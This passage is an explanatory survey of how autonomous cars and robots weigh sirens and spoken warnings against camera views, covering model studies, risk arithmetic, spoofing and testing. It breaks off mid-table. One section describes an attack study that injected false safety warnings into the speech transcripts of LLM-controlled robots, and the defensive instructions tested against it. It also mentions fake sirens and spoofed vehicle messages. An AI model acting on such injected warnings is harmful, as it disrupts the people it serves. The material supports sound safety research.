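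A tendency to answer "yes" is a simpler explanation for part of the drop. The researchers warn that "no" was the right answer to 92% of the conflict questions, so a model with this tendency would score very badly even if nothing misled it. InternVideo2 was also barely better than guessing on the full, balanced set, where it scored 52.3% when the researchers counted only clear yes/no answers.

The researchers also trained VideoLLaMA 2 in three stages, one of which placed each piece of sound beside the video frame from the same moment. Accuracy stayed between 49.0% and 50.2%, and only the model's preference changed. By the last stage it said "no" 65% of the time, regardless of the correct answer. Better synchronisation alone evidently doesn't teach a model to compare what it hears with what it sees.

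Sudheer and colleagues also traced the model's answer through its layers. Some components in layers 15 to 18 helped with conflicts, since switching them off produced more errors, but the model settled on its answer only around layer 25. They infer that the model detects the conflict and then overrides it, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. This would fit the interference that Selvakumar and colleagues found in late layers.

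*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that these models take notice of sound. The researchers asked models about 500 film clips and put a false detail in some of the questions, such as a "loud drumbeat" in a scene with soft strings. Seven of the eight open models caught at most 6.6% of the false details about sound. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors did much better, at 65 to 79% excluding one outlier. But a classifier given only the text of the question reached 71%, so much of this success may have come from the wording. The evidence of an internal signal was stronger for false details about the picture. A model's vectors may therefore encode the sound of a siren without the model detecting that it contradicts the picture.

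### Are the strongest models any better?

Most of these models are small and open, but two studies from May 2026 tested Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) used home videos of falls, crashes and breakages, where the picture strongly suggests a sound. They muted some clips and gave others the soundtrack of a different video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

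| Model | Sound present | Sound muted | Sound matches picture | Sound swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |

A larger model does not necessarily do better. MiMo-V2.5 has more than 30 times as many parameters as MiniCPM-o 4.5 but did worse on the muted clips. Wen and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 out of the comparison because the interface they used did not accept sound with video.

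In the film test, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 48.6% of the false details about sound, far more than the open models did, but it still did much better on the picture, where it caught 94.0%. It also tended to treat true statements as false, and answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly.

Newer models may still have this problem. *MOZAIC* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash and four other models could spot faked sound and video. None reliably detected altered sound when the video was present, and removing the sound changed overall accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. But a faked voice is much subtler than a siren.

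There is also good evidence that strong models can use sound. On multiple-choice questions written to require both sound and video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.7% with both, 22.4% with sound alone and 26.1% with video alone, according to *OmniReasoning* (2026). Counting every question it could answer from either one alone would give only 41.9%, so it must have combined them. Many older tests don't require models to do this. On one called Daily-Omni, a Qwen model that can't process audio scored 68.8%, against 84.6% for a related model that can. High scores on such tests can overstate how well a model uses sound, as *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) also warns.

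Models can also rely too heavily on sound when it is speech. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) includes videos in which the cause of an event is clearly visible but a voice confidently names a different one. The models' average accuracy on these videos was only 33%, because they tended to follow the voice. Across the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2% and people scored 88.6%. A car using a model like this might respond to a passer-by's mistaken shout while giving too little weight to a siren.

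Visual dominance also varies a lot between models. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short clips with swapped soundtracks and checked which events appeared in the captions. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event it could hear in 28 of 50 clips, while the two versions of video-SALMONN 2 Pro did so in 2 and 3. Ola-7B mentioned the heard event but not the visible one in 17 of 46 clips. Combining sound with video evidently does not always lead a model to ignore the sound.

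The figure for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B is a useful check because the same model scored 23% on the mismatched clips in Selvakumar and colleagues' study. Cascone and colleagues used clips with one distinct event each, gave credit for any mention of it, and did not deduct for sounds that weren't in the clip. The 23% does not mean that the model misses 77% of sirens.

### Would a car have the same problem?

These studies used artificial conflicts, such as a dog that sounds like a car, whereas a siren on an empty street is a natural one. Videos of city streets often include sirens from vehicles out of view, so a model may have learned to expect them. But the swapped sounds in the studies are mostly clear, while a distant siren may be barely audible over the tyres. None of the studies measured how often a model reports a siren from an unseen vehicle in recordings from a moving car, and no company appears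 to have published such a test of its own driving model.

Models make similar mistakes with footage filmed from a person's own viewpoint, which is closer to what a robot sees. In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026), a model attributed the sound of drawers closing to a hand hitting the bed.

A vehicle can avoid some of this by keeping its siren detector separate, because video can't interfere with a detector that doesn't receive it. The siren alert that Teslarati found in Tesla's firmware is an example of this approach. But if the detector's score goes to a driving network trained mainly on video, that network has to learn to act on the score, and ordinary driving offers few examples to learn from.

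When sound or video is missing, the combined classifier by John and Dabaja substitutes a learned placeholder. This should help if a camera fails. At a blind corner, though, the camera is working but shows a street with no ambulance in it. Good results with the video missing don't show how the classifier would handle that.

Training on conflicts between sound and video helps. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on about 10,000 examples and raised its average score on muted, swapped and mistimed sound by 28 percentage points, without making it worse at ordinary video questions. Training on mistimed sound barely helped with muted or swapped sound until the researchers added examples of those too. Training can also slightly increase false alarms. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), it made a Qwen model better at detecting objects that were making a sound, but the model's accuracy on silent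 ones fell by almost four points.

For a car, the training examples would have to include sirens from vehicles that never come into view, along with the correct response to each. Engineers could make some by adding recorded sirens to ordinary driving video, but the sound would need realistic echoes and muffling, or the model might learn to recognise the editing.

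## What should a machine do when a warning it hears contradicts what it sees?

Suppose a car approaches a junction on a green light and its microphones pick up a siren, but its cameras show an empty street. This is an audio-visual conflict, in which what a system hears and what it sees support different conclusions. Correcting a model's visual dominance would make it take account of the siren, but the car would still need a rule for what to do next. The right rule depends largely on why the street looks empty.

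### Three kinds of conflict

If a building hides the side street, the cameras will show an empty road whether or not an ambulance is coming, so the picture is only weak evidence against the siren. Xu and Sankar used recordings that include 42 vehicles approaching blind junctions. Neither a camera-based detector nor a model of a radar's field of view gave any real warning before the vehicles came into view, but the acoustic method detected 88% of them in advance.

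On an open road in daylight, the cameras would probably show any ambulance in the direction of the siren. Seeing none is therefore much stronger evidence that none is there, and the sound may well come from a radio or another street. But vision systems sometimes miss vehicles in plain view. Xu and Sankar measured how often by running a vehicle detector on images they had degraded in stages. It missed 4% of vehicles straight ahead in clean images, 14% of those 20 to 30 degrees to the side, and 97% under the heaviest image noise.

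Emergency vehicles may be harder to detect than other vehicles because of their lights. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with a red and blue light bar using the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, then ran common object detectors on the footage. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. In one pair of images, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. The effect occurred mainly in the dark.

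The researchers did not have access to Tesla's detection software. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System* adds that they tested only detection from images, while many vehicles also use radar and lidar. But a car that relies on cameras at night should not treat an unobstructed view as proof that it would have detected an ambulance.

The opposite conflict, in which the cameras show flashing lights but the microphones pick up no siren, is easier to settle. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) points out that emergency crews do not always use their sirens. Silence is therefore weak evidence that no emergency vehicle is present, and the car should respond to the lights.

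A spoken instruction can conflict with what a car sees even when the car's sensors are accurate. If someone shouts "stop" at a car that has a green light, the car may detect both the light and the shout correctly, so better sensors would not settle which should take priority. A police officer directing traffic can overrule a traffic light. A bystander's shout doesn't have that authority, but it is still evidence of a danger, such as a child behind the car.

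Gestures and manoeuvres can create the same conflict. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes one example, the highway patrol's traffic break, though sound is not known to have played a part.

### Weighing a siren against an empty picture

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much difference it makes what the machine sees. For illustration, suppose an emergency vehicle is nearby during 1 second in every 1,000. This is roughly consistent with Waymo's figure of one encounter every 100 miles, which at an average of 20 mph means one every five hours. If each encounter lasted 20 seconds, encounters would take up about 1 second in 900. Suppose also that the siren detector responds in 95% of the seconds with a real siren and in 1% of those without one.

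In 100,000 seconds of driving, 100 have an emergency vehicle nearby, and the detector responds in 95 of them. The other 99,900 seconds produce 999 false alarms. After one detection, the probability of a real vehicle is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

When there is no emergency vehicle, the cameras give a false alarm 1% of the time. When there is one, they miss it 70% of the time if the view is poor and 5% of the time if it is good.

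| Evidence | Real vehicles | False alarms | Probability of a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren detected | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Siren detected, poor view, cameras report nothing | 66.5 | 989 | 6.3% |
| Siren detected, good view, cameras report nothing | 4.75 | 989 | 0.5% |

Whether 6.3% is enough to act on depends on the costs. Suppose that ignoring a real emergency vehicle is 50 times as costly as responding to a false alarm. If p is the probability of a real vehicle, the car should respond when

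50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The car should therefore respond when the view is poor and carry on when it is good. The dividing line is a camera miss rate of about 21%. Ordinary vehicles in Xu and Sankar's clean images were well below that, but a flashing ambulance at night might not be.

The result depends just as much on the detector's false-alarm rate and the starting probability. Baidu's detector wrongly flagged more than 5% of clips without a siren. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one detection would raise the probability of an emergency vehicle to only 1.9%, which is too low to act on even before the car checks its cameras. But if the car knew of an emergency nearby and the starting probability were 1 in 100, the probability would be 4.6% even if the cameras had a good view and showed no emergency vehicle, and the car should respond. A system that always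 applies the same threshold to the detector's score will get some of these cases wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the cameras and microphones make mistakes independently. Xu and Sankar note that heavy rain can break this assumption by dirtying the lens and adding noise at the same time.

### The case for a small response first

If a warning has a 6.3% probability of being correct, about 15 in 16 responses to it are unnecessary. This may be acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator, but not if it stops each time.

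Real detectors can produce a lot of false alarms. At the setting Xu and Sankar used for their main results, their system produced 107 an hour when the car was stationary. They had only about six minutes of recordings without an approaching vehicle, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 214 an hour. When the car was moving, the same kind of setting detected only 29% of hidden vehicles. The earlier system's rule still detected 97% of them, but produced about 1,660 false alarms an hour.

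*RESCUE* (2026) shows how the time lost to each response limits the acceptable number of false alarms. The study tested software that monitors a robot arm for signs of failure, without using sound, and stops and resets the robot when it raises an alarm. For one robot control model, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but resetting the robot saved time overall only if the false alarm rate stayed below about 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%. For another model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The designers had aimed for 5%, which was far above both limits. The same monitor might have been worthwhile if an alarm had only slowed the robot down.

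A graduated response answers an uncertain warning with a cheap, reversible step, such as slowing, before a full stop or an evasive move. To see when this is better, suppose a needless stop costs 1 and a needless slowdown costs 0.1. If there is a real emergency vehicle, carrying on costs 50, slowing costs 10 because the car may still get in the way, and stopping costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

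| Situation | Carry on | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor view (6.3%) | 3.15 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Good view (0.5%) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Slowing is the best choice in both cases, although if the car could only carry on or stop, the best choice would differ between them. With these penalties, slowing is best at any probability between 0.25% and about 8%. It also gives the car time to collect more evidence and shortens its stopping distance.

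This result depends on a low penalty for slowing needlessly. If that penalty were 0.4, the car should stop when the view is poor and carry on when it is good, but never just slow down.

Some robots already respond in stages, though usually to camera input. The robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) slows to 70% of its normal speed when a person or object enters a zone extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond its table, and stops if anything enters the inner workspace. Factory workers repeatedly triggered these responses while loading and unloading materials. The researchers describe the monitor as a prototype, not a certified safety system.

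*From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot for older people that uses a 60-second check as its intermediate step. A single sign of trouble, such as closed eyes or lying down, starts the check, and the person can end it by saying "okay" or pressing a button. Someone dozing in a chair could set it off, and the researchers have not yet measured how often this happens in daily life. A minute is a reasonable time to wait before calling for help in a home, but a car that hears a siren has only a few seconds to respond.

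### When slowing or stopping does harm

Slowing down can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose another car is following 1.5 seconds behind at 50 km/h, a gap of 21 m, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by about 8 m if the car in front slows to 30 km/h, and closes completely if it stops. A driver following half a second behind has a gap of only 7 m, and would hit the car in front even if it just slowed to 30 km/h. Braking gently helps, because the driver behind can brake harder to make up for the late start.

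In tests reported in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used reflections to make an automated vehicle's lidar detect an obstacle that did not exist. When the false obstacle appeared only a few metres ahead, the vehicle stopped so abruptly that the researchers thought a following car would probably have hit it. In other trials it stopped in a live traffic lane. The tests did not involve sound, but a siren detector that can trigger emergency braking could cause the same kind of needless stop.

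Stopping may also be the wrong next step when the siren is real, because a stationary car can block the ambulance. A graduated response should therefore let the car choose what to do after slowing instead of always making it stop.

Another weakness is that one false detection makes another more likely. A song that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again a moment later. If detections were independent, a second would raise the 8.7% probability in the example to 90%, and the car could confidently do more than slow down. But if a false detection has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the second raises the probability only to 9.1%. Waiting for several detections in a row filters out brief noises but does little against a siren on the radio.

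A new kind of evidence is more useful than hearing the same sound again. The software could check whether the sound's direction changes as an approaching ambulance's would, or whether nearby drivers are pulling over. It could also treat a continuous sound from one place as a single event, so that a nearby radio would not slow the car repeatedly, but it would still have to detect a real siren if one started. Similarly, once a person has dismissed one of the home robot's checks, the robot does not start another for the same condition until that condition has cleared.

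### When the warning is a lie

False alarms can also be deliberate. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, April 2026) examines what happens when someone feeds short, false safety warnings to a robot controlled by a language model. Because the model is trained to heed warnings, it may stop the robot even when its software is working correctly.

The researchers simulated a home robot with four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a household scene, a transcript of nearby speech, the conversation so far and a task, such as fetching a baby's bottle. It then chose one of 25 actions. They inserted false warnings into the transcript and compared an ordinary set of instructions with six that told the model how to treat such warnings.

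The table shows the results for the five most effective warnings, averaged over the four models. "Any disruption" also includes calling a person or acknowledging the warning instead of doing the task.

| Instruction to the model | Needless stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 68% | 72% |
| Accept warnings only from a registered voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 31% | 50% |
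| Be cautious and alert a person, but do not stop on sound alone | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through a list of checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Distrust all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

Checking the picture more than halved the average number of needless stops, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemini's stops fell from 71% to 13%, while InternVL's rose from 45% to 71%. Step-by-step checking reduced Qwen's stops from 84% to 28%, but in most of the remaining trials the model acknowledged the warning or called someone, so the robot still made no progress. Qwen often did this even without a false warning, so the attack did not cause some of its disruption.

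The graduated response did better than its disruption score suggests, because Steinberg and Gal instructed the model to alert a person and then counted every such alert as disruption. They showed that models often fail to carry on after a false warning. But their list of actions had no specific option for slowing down, so they did not test how well a robot would work with one.

The main question is how many real warnings each instruction would make the robot ignore. Steinberg and Gal state that every instruction that reduced needless stops also weakened the response to real hazards, but they give figures only for the instruction to distrust all audio. Under it, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards. With visual checking, the graduated response or step-by-step checking, the models might miss far fewer hazards, or nearly as many. Without figures for these three,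 nobody can tell which best balances avoiding needless stops with responding to real hazards.

The test was also harder than it needed to be because the models received only a transcript, in which a real warning and a false one could look identical. A robot with a microphone array could also use the speaker's direction and tone of voice, and a mobile robot could go and look, as the one in *HomeEmergency* does. The instruction to trust only a registered voice failed partly because a transcript contains no voice to recognise. A system has to check the voice before it turns speech into text.

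Steinberg and Gal also found that several different warnings stopped the models more often than one warning repeated. The models apparently took the different warnings as independent confirmation, although all of them came from the same source. Counting a radio siren twice is the same mistake, but here someone can cause it on purpose. Software could reduce the problem by grouping warnings by where the sound comes from and limiting the weight of each source.

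### Fake sirens and fake emergency vehicles

There appears to be no well-documented case of anyone using a fake siren to stop a robotaxi. The closest evidence comes from *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), which altered sounds so that a general-purpose sound recogniser would mislabel them. Some still fooled it after the researchers played and re-recorded them on a noisy street and inside a vehicle. The study tested publicly available recognisers, so we can infer little from its success rates about the siren detector in any particular car.

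A fake siren can be simple. Baidu's researchers trained their detector with a siren mounted on an ordinary test car. A detector that recognises such a siren is working correctly, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle is entitled to use it. Flashing lights do not prove that either, since the *PaniCar* researchers bought theirs online.

Someone impersonating a police officer is mainly a threat to a robotaxi's passengers. Waymo tells riders that its cars recognise police sirens and lights and pull over as appropriate. It advises anyone who feels threatened to call 911, and warns that the car may then stay where it is until the police arrive. That could be the wrong response if the person outside is an impostor. A human driver who doubts that a police car is genuine can drive slowly to a busy place and phone the police. A robotaxi could do the same while the company's staff check with the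 dispatcher, although a real officer might take this for a refusal to stop.

Digital alerts can be more trustworthy than sound, because a sender can sign them cryptographically and a certificate can limit who may claim to be an ambulance. But a signature proves only which device sent the message. *SECREDAS* (2023), a report on a European project, explains that a vehicle's transmitter can validly sign false data that has already been tampered with. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego (2026) gave real devices false satellite positions, and nothing detected the deception.

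*Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a simulation in which an ordinary car copied an ambulance's message and resent it, and three cars ahead stopped to let it through. Checking the message against microphones and cameras would make this attack harder, because the impostor would also need a convincing siren and lights. But a car that required all three signals would ignore a real ambulance hidden behind a building.

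### Heed, confirm, weigh or ask?

Aviation offers the best precedent for always heeding a warning. Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* (2008) tells pilots to follow this instruction promptly, even if it contradicts what they see or what a controller tells them. It cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while the system was telling them to climb. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* has the same rule, but makes an exception if following the instruction would endanger the aircraft.

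This works in the air because the system receives radio replies from the other aircraft, chooses a manoeuvre and usually has plenty of empty sky for it. A siren detector provides only a sound and perhaps a rough direction, and the car may have a cyclist beside it. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that guarding against the worst case behind every obstruction may be impossible, or may make a car so cautious that it hardly gets anywhere. They propose limiting the probability of danger instead.

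Pilots have more freedom when the warning is about the ground. ICAO's *Guidance for Operators on Training Programme*, from the UN's aviation body, says they must never ignore such a warning and should normally climb at once. But in daylight and clear conditions, if the aircraft is obviously in no danger, they may treat the warning as a less urgent "caution". In poor visibility they have to climb, even if the warning stops, until they can see that they are clear of the ground or have reached a safe altitude. The siren example makes a similar distinction between a poor view and a good one. The guidance also discourages pilots from deciding during the flight whether an alert is false, and leaves that to the later investigation.

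Requiring visual confirmation would protect a machine from false alarms caused by radios, pranks and many software errors. It would also remove the main benefit of hearing, which is early warning of things the machine can't yet see. At Xu and Sankar's blind junctions, that warning came an average of 1.7 seconds ahead. Confirmation makes more sense before a drastic step, such as reporting a fire or swerving into another lane, provided the machine acts cautiously while it checks.

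Weighing the evidence avoids both extremes, but the designer needs to know how often the detector and cameras fail in rain, at night and at different junctions, and these rates are hard to obtain. Xu and Sankar found that their method of setting the alarm threshold transferred well to a new junction, where the system detected 86% of hidden vehicles. When they also left that junction out of the sound recogniser's training, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose from 97 to 282 an hour, so a system using the earlier figures would have greatly overestimated the detector's reliability.

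A machine can also ask a person. This is a good choice for a slow robot beside someone who can answer, but remote assistance is usually too slow when an ambulance is approaching. The remote worker may also have only the car's camera video, and someone who sees an empty street without hearing the siren could easily tell the car to continue. Remote assistance would be more useful in such cases if the worker could also hear the sound outside the car.

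The right approach depends on the warning. A machine should act on a level-crossing bell or a carbon monoxide alarm whatever its cameras show. For a siren in traffic, both ignoring it and stopping for it can be dangerous, so the machine should weigh the evidence within fixed limits, such as never driving past a school bus's stop arm to make way.

### Who can give a machine orders?

A shout can be evidence, a command or both. A child who shouts "stop" has no authority over a car but may have a good reason to shout. A machine can respond to the shout as evidence without knowing who the speaker is. Authority matters when the machine would have no other reason to obey, for example when an officer orders a car to reverse out of a street that looks safe.

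Crane operators have long dealt with this problem because they often cannot see where the load is going. Under OSHA's *Signals—general requirements* (2012), part of the US workplace safety rules, anyone who notices a safety problem must signal the operator or the signaller to stop, and the operator must obey a stop signal from anyone. But only one person at a time may direct the crane's movements. The more recent text published by FindLaw has the same rules. A robot could likewise accept "stop" from anyone but "go" or "back up" only from someone authorized to give that order, which would fit with treating speech as untrusted input.

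The crane rules also show how much preparation spoken orders need. The operator and the signaller must agree on the voice signals before work begins and be able to communicate in the same language. Each order must give the function and direction, then the distance or speed, then a stop command. Directions are given from the operator's point of view, and when someone is signalling to several cranes, each order must identify the crane it is for. A firefighter's "Back up!" meets almost none of these conditions. It does not specify how far to go or, if four robotaxis are waiting in a row, which should move. Emergency services and robotaxi companies could agree on a short set of standard phrases, but crews would have to remember them under pressure.

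A crane operator who loses contact with the signaller must stop the crane until they can communicate again. The Waymo that stopped obeying an officer after something blocked its view did not wait for contact to resume. But a stopped car is more likely than a stopped crane to block an ambulance, so it cannot always wait for the next signal.

A vehicle may not respond correctly even to an officer with clear authority. William White, a police lieutenant in Austin, told the Police Executive Research Forum that Cruise's cars had trouble "deciphering lights and sirens" in 2023 and 2024. When motorcycle officers tried to direct traffic, the cars kept approaching them, until the officers feared for their safety. It is unclear from White's account whether the cars failed to detect the sirens or detected them and responded badly.

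At some scenes, the machine also has to work out whom an order is for. An officer who shouts "stop" at a suspect may not want a passing robotaxi to stop beside them, because the safest place for the car may be farther down the street. InsideEVs' *The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car* describes a Waymo that drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles, where a vehicle would have to interpret lights, body language and shouted commands at once. The article does not establish whether sound affected what the car did.

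Deciding how long a machine should obey a shout is as hard as deciding how long it should remember an officer's hand signal. How long it stops could depend on who is speaking. After a bystander's shout, the car could stop if that is safe, check all around and then move off slowly if it finds nothing wrong. After an officer's order, it would wait until the officer or someone in contact with the scene cancelled the order, unless it had to make way for an emergency vehicle.

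## How is a machine's response to sirens and other warnings tested?

A test can check up to five steps in a car's response to a siren: detecting, locating, interpreting, deciding and acting. The table lists the four main test methods from least to most realistic.

| Method | Steps it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound | Detecting and locating | The recording continues unchanged, whatever the car would have done |
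| Simulation | Interpreting, deciding and acting; detecting and locating only if the simulator produces sound | Traffic and echoes behave only as someone programmed them |
| Closed course with real emergency vehicles | All five | Few trials, in conditions the testers arranged |
| Logs of encounters on the road | All five | A siren that the car missed may not appear in its log |

### Recorded sound

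Most published accuracy figures for siren detectors come from recordings, which are cheap to use and let researchers compare systems on the same sounds. Researchers can also reuse them for years. Xu and Sankar, for example, tested their 2026 software on recordings from the roof array that Schulz and colleagues described in 2020.

Useful recordings are scarce, however, because someone has to establish where each sound came from. Liu and colleagues collected their own because few datasets combine sound with vehicle positions measured by lidar. Their dataset has 164 scenes of about 5 to 9 seconds each, 65 recorded with the car stationary and 99 with it moving. The labels mark cars, motorcycles and other vehicles, but not sirens.

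Testers can also record a sound and the background noise separately and mix them later. *CAVEMOVE* (2025) does this for voices inside cars. The researchers played a sweep tone from each seat to measure the impulse response, which describes how the cabin changes a sound on its way to each microphone. Software can apply that response to any voice and add driving noise at a realistic level. The same method would work for sirens with a loudspeaker outside the car, but each measurement is valid for only one siren position, so a single measurement can't reproduce the sound of a moving ambulance.

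### How to simulate a siren

Yin, Damiano and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Acoustic Perception for Automotive Applications*, describe a simulator for moving sirens called pyroadacoustics. The user supplies a clean siren recording, the ambulance's path and the positions of the microphones. The software then delays and weakens the recording according to how far the sound has to travel. In simplified form,

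sound received at time t = siren(t − d/c) / d

where d is the distance the sound travelled and c is the speed of sound. The Doppler effect follows from the changing delay. If an ambulance approaches at 20 m/s from 100 m away, its sound takes 0.292 seconds to arrive at first and 0.233 seconds one second later. One second of siren therefore reaches the microphone in 0.942 seconds, and its pitch rises by about 6%. When the speed is constant, a shortcut in *Teaching Physical Awareness to LLMs through Sounds* is to resample the whole recording, which has the same effect as playing it slightly fast or slow.

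The simulator also adds an echo from the road, with filters for how asphalt reflects sound and air absorbs it. This echo can greatly change the sound that reaches the microphone. If the siren and microphone are both 2 m above the road and 50 m apart, the reflected sound travels 16 cm farther than the direct sound. That is about half a wavelength at 1,000 Hz, so the two partly cancel and a tone at that pitch briefly fades.

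Yin and colleagues used the simulator to make 15,000 clips of sirens and horns, and mixed in noise from 2.5 hours of city and traffic recordings. In the hardest clips, the noise had 1,000 times the power of the siren. But the simulator handles only one sound source at a time, and the road is the only surface that reflects sound. Because it doesn't model buildings, it can't reproduce the sound of an ambulance hidden round a corner, where hearing matters most.

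Indoor simulators are further ahead in this respect. *SonicSim* (2024) simulates moving sound sources in 3D rooms, models how the materials affect echoes, and allows any microphone array layout. It was made for speech research, but a tester could use the same approach to simulate a smoke alarm sounding two rooms away from a robot.

### Why most driving simulators are silent

Much research on automated driving uses CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. *DReyeVR* (2022), a version for people driving in virtual reality, added engine, voice and collision sounds because CARLA had no sound from the surrounding world. In *CARLAverse*, Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten (2026) found that simulators still often lack realistic sound propagation. Their system places sirens and other sounds in the virtual city and plays each participant a mix over headphones or loudspeakers. They have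 not yet published a validation of the sound, and they designed it for human listeners. A siren detector needs a separate signal for each microphone, with accurate differences in arrival time between them.

Both projects added sound because people drive in their simulators. But driving software usually learns from datasets that are mostly camera, lidar and radar recordings, so there is probably little demand for simulated sound. Without it, developing software that uses sound is harder.

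Sound is also hard to simulate. The sounds that reach a microphone at any moment left their sources at different times and took different routes, so the simulator has to keep track of objects' earlier positions as well as their current ones. It can draw each camera image from current positions alone because light arrives almost instantly.

Even tests described as "multimodal" can leave out sound. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests AI models in 100 interactive driving scenarios, and its "multimodal" input consists of front-camera images, an overhead view and navigation cues.

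A simulator without sound can still test how a car responds to an emergency vehicle it can see. Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator, includes one in which an emergency vehicle approaches quickly from behind. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a system called BevAD that learned to merge into slower traffic and let the vehicle pass, but only when trained on a larger dataset. Earlier systems failed because they lacked all-round cameras or had too few training examples. These results don't show how a car would respond to an ambulance hidden by a building.

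### SIREN-Bench

*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), released in August, contains no siren sounds, despite its name. It joins CARLA to SUMO, a program that simulates traffic across a road network. The two programs advance together in steps of 0.05 seconds. SUMO plans the emergency vehicle's route and determines which other vehicles should make way. CARLA turns these plans into steering, throttle and braking, and generates the camera and lidar data.

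CARLA's detailed control covers vehicles near the emergency vehicle. It starts when a vehicle comes within 40 m and ends when the distance reaches 50 m, so that vehicles near the edge don't keep switching in and out. A vehicle with no room to make way tries again at later steps. Once it starts to give way, it continues until the emergency vehicle has passed. Delays and partly formed corridors can therefore develop from the traffic without being scripted.

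The platform has four emergency levels:

| Level | Siren setting | Emergency vehicle | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Off | Follows the normal rules | Drive normally |
| L1 | Off | May pass red lights and stop signs and use the shoulder | Drive normally |
| L2 | On | Same privileges as L1 | Change lanes to clear its path when they can |
| L3 | On | Same privileges as L1 | Move to the edge of their lane and stop until it has passed |

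The siren is only a setting that goes with a particular set of rules for the other vehicles. The models under test do not receive its sound. They also do not appear to receive a label that it is on, because the inputs Zhu and colleagues describe are past vehicle positions, lidar data, and front-camera video with a text prompt. The sensors are mounted on the ambulance, so the models analyse traffic from its position and never have to give way to it.

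The tests cover seven situations and three tasks. In the prediction task, a model forecasts where each vehicle will be over the next 5 seconds, and its score is the average error in metres. In the detection task, a model finds vehicles in lidar data and gets a score from 0 to 1, which falls when it misses vehicles or reports ones that aren't there. The table compares DeMo+RealMotion, the learned predictor that did best on average, with a simple calculation that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. The detection scores are averages over four detectors.

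| Situation | Siren setting | Error, constant velocity | Error, learned predictor | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing between two queues | On | 1.63 m | 1.62 m | 0.42 |
| Traffic clearing a lane | On | 1.17 m | 1.43 m | 0.41 |
| Red light, traffic in same direction | Off | 0.96 m | 2.35 m | 0.63 |
| Red light, crossing traffic | Off | 0.68 m | 1.64 m | 0.61 |
| Stop sign, traffic in same direction | Off | 1.95 m | 2.41 m | 0.47 |
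| Stop sign, crossing traffic | Off | 2.86 m | 2.50 m | 0.55 |
| Turning right on the shoulder | On | 0.85 m | 1.23 m | 0.59 |

On average, the simple calculation was off by 1.44 m and the learned predictor by 1.88 m. The learned models had trained on ordinary traffic from other sources, so part of their error may come from the unfamiliar simulator rather than the emergency vehicle. Detection was worst where vehicles crowded together to make way. But each situation had only one recorded episode for these two tasks, so the street layout or traffic in that episode could also explain the difference.

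In the third task, five AI models that interpret images classified each of 105 videos as normal, a near miss or a collision. The table also gives each model's F1 score for each class.

| Model | Videos classified correctly | F1, normal | F1, near miss | F1, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.5% | 82.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 49.5% | 74.8% | 0% | 11.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47.6% | 57.1% | 40.5% | 0% |
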